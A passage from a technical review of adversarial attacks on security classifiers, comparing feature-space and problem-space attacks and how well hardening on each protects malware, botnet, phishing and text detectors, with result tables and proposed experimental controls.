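| Their own method | 45.6 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 18.9 |

At 10:1, reweighting improved both figures. At 100:1, it helped the rare classes but hurt the common ones, and the overall rate fell. The paper's own method combines reweighting with a training step that pushes the classes apart, which fits the role of separation in the paper's model. This method did better at both ratios, but at 100:1 the network still misclassified four in five attacked images from the rare classes.

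Both remedies produce a new classifier, so they can't make two published results comparable. Within one experiment, they don't harm a comparison of attack spaces as long as both attacks target the same new classifier.

Reporting separate rates doesn't require changing the classifier. At a minimum, a paper can give the detection rate for malicious samples and the false positive rate for benign ones. Stratified reporting also gives the rate and number of samples for each kind of sample within a class. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) does something similar for images, plotting the accuracy of the rarest classes separately as imbalance grows. Readers can use the rates for each kind to work out how an attack would perform on a different mix, with the same weighted average that adjusts for difficulty.

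This works only for kinds with enough samples. The dataset that Raj and colleagues used contains just five flows of one kind of spoofing, so reserving a fifth for testing leaves one test flow, and the detection rate can only be 0 or 100%. The shares also need to be right, but the paper gives two different counts of password guessing flows, 6,380 and 37,089.

When a detector names the type of attack, only the attack samples that it labels benign have evaded detection. Labelling a port scan as a different kind of scan lowers the F1 score but still raises an alarm. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that, under attack, samples from vulnerable classes tend to be misclassified as particular other classes, a pattern that per-class accuracy does not show.

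Balanced datasets are often criticized for misrepresenting deployment. Arp and colleagues point out that the probability of installing malware is usually much lower in practice than in experiments. In a test set, this difference affects precision and accuracy but not the rates within each class. Anyone who knows those rates can put a realistic $\pi$ into the formula for precision. In the example at the start of this section, if one sample in 1,000 were malicious, precision would be about 9% before the attack and 7% after it.

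The precision estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate, which a small balanced test set measures imprecisely. Five false alarms among 500 benign samples are consistent with a rate from about 0.3% to 2.3%, so precision after the attack could be anywhere from about 3% to 20%. The experimenter can narrow these ranges by testing many more benign samples, without changing the number of malicious ones.

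The objection is stronger for the training set, because no formula can convert one trained classifier into another. The Zenodo detectors in *SpacePhish* were trained on equal numbers of phishing and benign pages, although the original collection had about 40 benign pages for each phishing page. The threshold can be reset to account for this, but a detector trained at 40:1 might also rely on different features, which might change how much damage each attack does. An experimenter could check by training one detector at each ratio, setting both to the same false positive rate and running both attacks against each. Neither DUMB nor DUMBer tests this, because neither compares attack spaces.

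## Comparing attack spaces by the defences they train

In the comparisons so far, researchers run two attacks against one detector and count the evasions. They can also compare attack spaces by how well training on attacks from each space protects a detector. They train one copy of a classifier on feature-space attacks and another on problem-space attacks, then run the same realistic attack against both. If the two copies resist it equally well, a defender can train on altered feature vectors and skip the slow work of altering real objects.

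Let $h_0$ be the original classifier, $h_F$ and $h_P$ the copies hardened in the feature space and the problem space, and $R(A, h)$ the detection rate of $h$ under the final attack $A$. Feature-space hardening recovers this share of the protection:

$$S = \frac{R(A, h_F) - R(A, h_0)}{R(A, h_P) - R(A, h_0)}$$

An $S$ of 1 means altered vectors were as useful for training as altered objects, and 0 means they were useless. If problem-space hardening barely helped, the denominator is close to zero and $S$ means little.

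The attack that evades a detector more often may not train the better defence. Suppose an attacker sets the address length to zero in every phishing page's feature vector and evades the detector every time. A detector retrained on those vectors learns that a length of zero means phishing, which doesn't help against someone who edits real pages. An attack that rarely succeeds could train a better defence if it changes the same features as real edits do.

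### Text, botnet traffic and Windows malware

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether training on unrealistic examples, which take little computation to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks. One of their three tasks was detecting traffic from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely.

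| Task and model | Realistic attack | Unrealistic attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text, small language model | TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms | DeepWordBug changes characters within words |
| Botnet traffic, neural network | FENCE changes features within the rules that link them | PGD follows the gradient and ignores the rules |
| Windows malware, random forest | AIMED alters program files and checks that they still work | PGD; MoEvA2, a genetic search that obeys rules; U-MoEvA2, the same search without rules |

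Only the malware case compares feature-space attacks with problem-space attacks. All the text attacks change the text itself, and both botnet attacks change feature vectors. The study as a whole therefore compares realistic attacks with unrealistic ones, which is a different distinction from the one between problem space and feature space.

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked their labelling of attacks as realistic or unrealistic. A proofreading tool filtered out 87% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and 7% of TextFooler's. All of FENCE's vectors obeyed the rules for botnet features, and none of PGD's did. In the malware case, MoEvA2's vectors also obeyed every rule, but Dyrmishi and colleagues still labelled the attack unrealistic because nobody can be sure of turning its vectors back into programs. Among the attacks labelled realistic, FENCE has the least certain label. Its designers say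 that its vectors correspond to possible traffic, but the experiment generated no traffic, and the home-network recordings by Verkerken and colleagues showed that records can obey the rules and still be misleading.

Within each task, every attack supplied the same number of examples for hardening. These are the percentages of attacked texts that the language model classified correctly on three datasets, with $S$ worked out from them:

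| Dataset | Final attack | Original model | Hardened on DeepWordBug | Hardened on TextFooler | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 | 0.31 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.2 | 19.6 | 27.5 | 0.48 |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 | 0.24 |
| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.5 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 0.36 |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 | 0.12 |
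| AG News | PWWS | 32.4 | 39.9 | 45.7 | 0.56 |

Training on the unrealistic attack gave partial protection in every case. Extending this training from five passes through the data to as many as 20 never made it as protective as training on TextFooler.

On botnet traffic, hardening on the unrealistic attack, PGD, worked as well as hardening on the realistic one, FENCE. Before hardening, the detectors for the Neris, Rbot and Virut botnets caught 0%, 85% and 71% of the flows that FENCE had altered. After hardening on either attack, all three caught 100%. (The text of the paper gives slightly different figures, a gain of 96 points from PGD and 95.3 from FENCE.) A stronger final attack might still show a difference between the two defences. Detectors that flag nearly everything could also score 100%, and the paper gives no false positive rates to rule this out.

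On malware, the original forest detected 76.3% of the programs that AIMED had altered. Hardening on PGD, MoEvA2 and U-MoEvA2 changed that rate to 76.8%, 75.8% and 75.4% respectively, while hardening on AIMED raised it to 95.2%. With about 1,070 test programs, the three small changes are well within the range expected from chance. Quadrupling the number of feature-space examples to 6,000 also made no visible difference.

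### Why the three cases disagree

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing the changes that the attacks make. They measure direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two attacks push a sample the same way and 0 when their directions are unrelated. They measure size by what they call aggressiveness:

$$\frac{D(x, \hat{x})}{D(x, x^{nn})}$$

The numerator is the distance from the original sample $x$ to its attacked version $\hat{x}$. The denominator is the distance from $x$ to the nearest ordinary sample that the model correctly places in the class the attacker wants.

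| Case | Cosine similarity | Size, unrealistic | Size, realistic | Protection from unrealistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Tweet Offensive | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Full |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Full |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Full |
| Windows malware | 0.39 | 0.01–0.02 | 42.26 | None |

The two measures set malware apart from the rest, but they don't explain why text and botnets differ. The text attacks are closer to each other in size than the attacks on Neris and Virut are, yet they gave less protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues point to other properties to explain this. TextFooler's examples are more spread out than DeepWordBug's, so training on DeepWordBug leaves some regions that TextFooler reaches uncovered. In the botnet attacks, PGD and FENCE change the same feature most, the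 bytes sent from one network port.

These explanations are plausible, but three cases are too few to test them, and the cases also differ in the type of classifier and how it was hardened. The language model had one ordinary pass through the data and then trained only on attacked texts. The botnet detector trained on new attacked examples throughout, and the forest was retrained once with a fixed set of attacked examples added.

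The size of AIMED's changes is also uncertain. Dyrmishi and colleagues list a standard deviation of 0 for AIMED and 629 for MoEvA2, but MoEvA2's average is only 0.02. Because a ratio of distances can't be negative, 1,500 examples with that average could have a standard deviation of at most about 1. The paper probably swapped the two standard deviations. If so, a few extreme programs account for most of AIMED's average of 42.

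Even so, AIMED's largest changes were much larger than PGD's, so the malware result doesn't separate the effect of the attack space from that of the size of the changes. PGD was also at a disadvantage because a random forest has no gradient. The researchers computed the PGD examples against a separate neural network instead, and some may never have fooled the forest. MoEvA2 doesn't need a gradient, but it changed almost only byte-frequency features, while AIMED also changed many features for the system functions a program imports. A feature-space attack that changed the same features as AIMED, and by as much, would show whether the space itself matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues propose something similar as future work, which is to guide attacks that need little computation towards the direction and size of realistic ones.

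### Hardening Android detectors on 40 apps

Berger and colleagues focused on comparing attack spaces. They hardened three Android malware detectors: Drebin, a linear classifier; Drebin-DNN, a neural network that uses the same yes-or-no features; and MaMaDroid, here a random forest whose features are the probabilities of moving from one group of function calls to another.

They started from 40 malicious apps, attacked them, added the resulting vectors to the training data, retrained and repeated. One feature-space attack, Coordinate Greedy, looks for changes that lower the malware score and pays a penalty for distance. The other, Salt & Pepper, changes random features until the classifier errs. The final attacks altered 100 other malicious apps. The table gives the percentage detected:

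| Detector | What the final attack alters | Original | Hardened on Coordinate Greedy | Hardened on Salt & Pepper | Hardened on the final attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Calls and strings | 65 | 80 | 69 | 90 |
| Drebin | Strings only | 80 | 78 | 85 | 92 |
| Drebin | All permission requests | 42 | 53 | 55 | 88 |
| Drebin | Some permission requests | 47 | 59 | 53 | 84 |
| Drebin-DNN | Calls and strings | 77 | 74 | 78 | 80 |
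| Drebin-DNN | Strings only | 84 | 84 | 83 | 84 |
| Drebin-DNN | All permission requests | 61 | 50 | 62 | 88 |
| Drebin-DNN | Some permission requests | 59 | 51 | 63 | 81 |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, guided by statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that feature-space hardening gives too little protection. The MaMaDroid and permission rows strongly support this conclusion. The string rows provide little evidence, because with 100 apps a result of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. The figures also vary within the paper, and a later table gives 77 instead of 88 for Drebin-DNN.

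The proposed explanation is that hiding strings often changes no feature that the detector reads, so most of the altered apps still look malicious. Permission requests strongly affect Drebin's output, so altering them reduces detection more and leaves more room for hardening to improve it. But hardening with Coordinate Greedy made Drebin-DNN 11 and 8 points worse against the permission attacks.

The zeros for MaMaDroid show that two particular feature-space attacks failed. The real attacks move probability from some features to others. Coordinate Greedy instead adds 0.01 to one value at a time, which can produce vectors that no app could have, since the probabilities of leaving a group must add up to 1. Berger and colleagues argue that feature-space attacks can't imitate the way real attacks move probability, but neither of the two they tried was built to do so.

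### Recent work on problem-space hardening

A defender can also harden a classifier without any attacked samples. Pierazzi and colleagues tested Sec-SVM, a version of Drebin that limits the weight of any one feature so that an attacker has to change more of them. Their attack on real apps still evaded it every time, not counting apps that their software failed to process. The attacker knew everything about the model and had no fixed limit on the number of added features, so the success rate couldn't show how much extra work Sec-SVM required. Sec-SVM also caught only 69% of unattacked malware, while ordinary Drebin caught 90%.

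*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025) adds experiments on adversarial training to that paper, which brings it closer to the hardening comparisons above.

*REPLICANT*, from August 2026, tests whether it matters which problem-space attack a defender trains on. It compares hardening on its own attack, which learns a general strategy from many malware samples, with hardening on the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which picks the most damaging change at each step. Both attackers choose from the same stock of benign code fragments and can see the target's scores. After 15 rounds of hardening, these were the average attack success rates over seven Android detectors, in per cent:

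| Hardened on | Final attack: *REPLICANT* | Final attack: Pierazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *REPLICANT* | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | 62.4 | 35.6 |

Detectors hardened on *REPLICANT* did better against both attacks, including the one that the other detectors had trained on. Their advantage against that other attack comes almost entirely from the two linear detectors. For the other five, the averages in the right-hand column are 19% and 20%. The advantage against *REPLICANT* itself is not due to the linear detectors, since the averages for the other five in the left-hand column are 10% and 58%.

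The researchers credit the variety of the training examples, because their attack explores many combinations of changes while the step-by-step attack keeps returning to a few. The number of examples may also have contributed, since the researchers' procedure collects every evasive sample found while the attack is learning and doubles the length of the learning phase every five rounds.

In a further experiment, detectors were hardened using only half of the code fragments. An attacker with the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time against the detectors hardened on *REPLICANT*, while an attacker with all the fragments succeeded 91.3% of the time. The attack space and search method were the same in both cases, so problem-space training protected mainly against the edits it included.

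Hardening can also wear off. When the researchers updated hardened detectors each month with newly labelled apps, the average success rate of an attack strategy learned before deployment rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Adding freshly attacked apps to each update kept the rate at 0.6%. An attacker who kept learning would probably have done better in every case.

### Five controls

An experimenter can attribute a difference between two hardened copies to the attack space only by holding five things fixed. The table shows which of these were held fixed in the malware case from Dyrmishi and colleagues, the Android study by Berger and colleagues, and *REPLICANT*, which compares two attacks within the problem space.

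| Control | Dyrmishi and colleagues | Berger and colleagues | *REPLICANT* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same original samples | Yes, 1,500 programs | Yes, 40 apps | Yes, the same training data |
| Same number of added examples | Yes | Not fixed; depends on what each attack finds | Not fixed; depends on what each attack finds |
| Same training effort | No | Not equalised | 15 rounds each, but different search effort |
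| Same performance without an attack | Nearly, 90.6–91.2% accuracy | Similar ranking quality, thresholds not matched | No, average F1 of 74.8 and 77.3 in the first month |
| Same final attack | Yes, but one copy trained on it | Yes, but one copy trained on it | Yes, with each attack used in turn |

Comparing attacks on equal numbers of examples shows how much a classifier learns from each example, but a defender deciding which attack to spend money on needs a comparison at equal effort. AIMED took about 45 seconds per example and PGD 0.002 seconds, so 1,500 examples took roughly 19 hours with AIMED and 3 seconds with PGD. Even the enlarged set of 6,000 PGD examples took only 12 seconds, so the experiment doesn't settle which of the two is the better use of equal time. It comes closer to doing so for MoEvA2, which took 36 seconds per example. Its 6,000 examples would have taken about 60 hours,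 roughly three times as long as AIMED's 1,500, and they still didn't help.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement at a small scale, no computing budget will make them work. Testing a fourfold increase is not enough to establish this, although the flat results make a sudden improvement at larger scales seem unlikely.

Performance without an attack matters because a detector can become more robust by raising more false alarms. Hardening usually adds malicious samples to the training set, which shifts the class balance and can make the classifier flag more samples, both benign and malicious. Berger and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a detector ranks malicious samples above benign ones across all thresholds. Two detectors with the same area can have different false positive rates at the thresholds they use,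 so the experimenter still has to match those rates.

It also helps to harden a third copy on the same number of extra malicious samples that no attack has changed. If this copy also improves, the extra malware accounts for some of the gain. The PGD copy in the malware case is close to such a control because its 1,500 extra malware vectors were barely altered. It improved by only half a point, so AIMED's gain of 19 points can't be due just to more malware in the training set.

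### Testing a defence on an attack it has already met

A copy has an advantage if the final attack also supplied its training examples. Berger and colleagues expected this and treated the copy hardened on the final attack as an upper bound. However, that copy has become familiar with both an attack space and one particular attack, and only its familiarity with the space is relevant to comparing attack spaces.

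In the text experiments, training on DeepWordBug gave 12–31% of the protection that training on TextFooler gave when the final attack was TextFooler. This rose to 36–56% when the final attack was PWWS, which neither copy had been trained on. The gap was smaller but remained, and PWWS still isn't neutral, since it replaces words with synonyms as TextFooler does.

Berger and colleagues also tested each problem-space defence against the other attacks, which allows a similar check. Their attacks on Drebin's features fall into two pairs, one aimed at an app's code and the other at its permission requests. These are the average changes in detection, in percentage points, calculated from their results:

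| Hardened on | Drebin | Drebin-DNN |
|---|---|---|
| The final attack itself | +31 | +12 |
| A problem-space attack from the other pair | +16 | 0 |
| A feature-space attack | +8 | −2 |

On Drebin, hardening on a different kind of real attack still helped twice as much as hardening on vectors. On the neural network, it helped no more than doing nothing, so most of the apparent benefit of problem-space hardening depended on having seen the same or a closely related attack. (These averages are rough. They combine results from separate runs, and one of the code attacks also writes to the file that holds the permission requests.)

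A final attack from the feature space would favour the other copy, so the test still wouldn't be neutral. If the defender is worried about people who alter real objects, the final attack has to alter real objects too. The fairest choice is a problem-space attack that neither copy trained on and that uses different edits from those in training. The experimenter should run it afresh against each copy, because reusing samples that evaded the original classifier gives the attacker no chance to adapt. Several such attacks are better than one, because the results in every study here depended heavily on the attack.

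A defender who also worries about intruders needs to test against a second final attack that writes directly to the feature vector. Problem-space hardening might do badly against it, for the same reason that training on zero-length addresses doesn't stop a phisher. Neither Dyrmishi and colleagues nor Berger and colleagues report this test for their problem-space defences.
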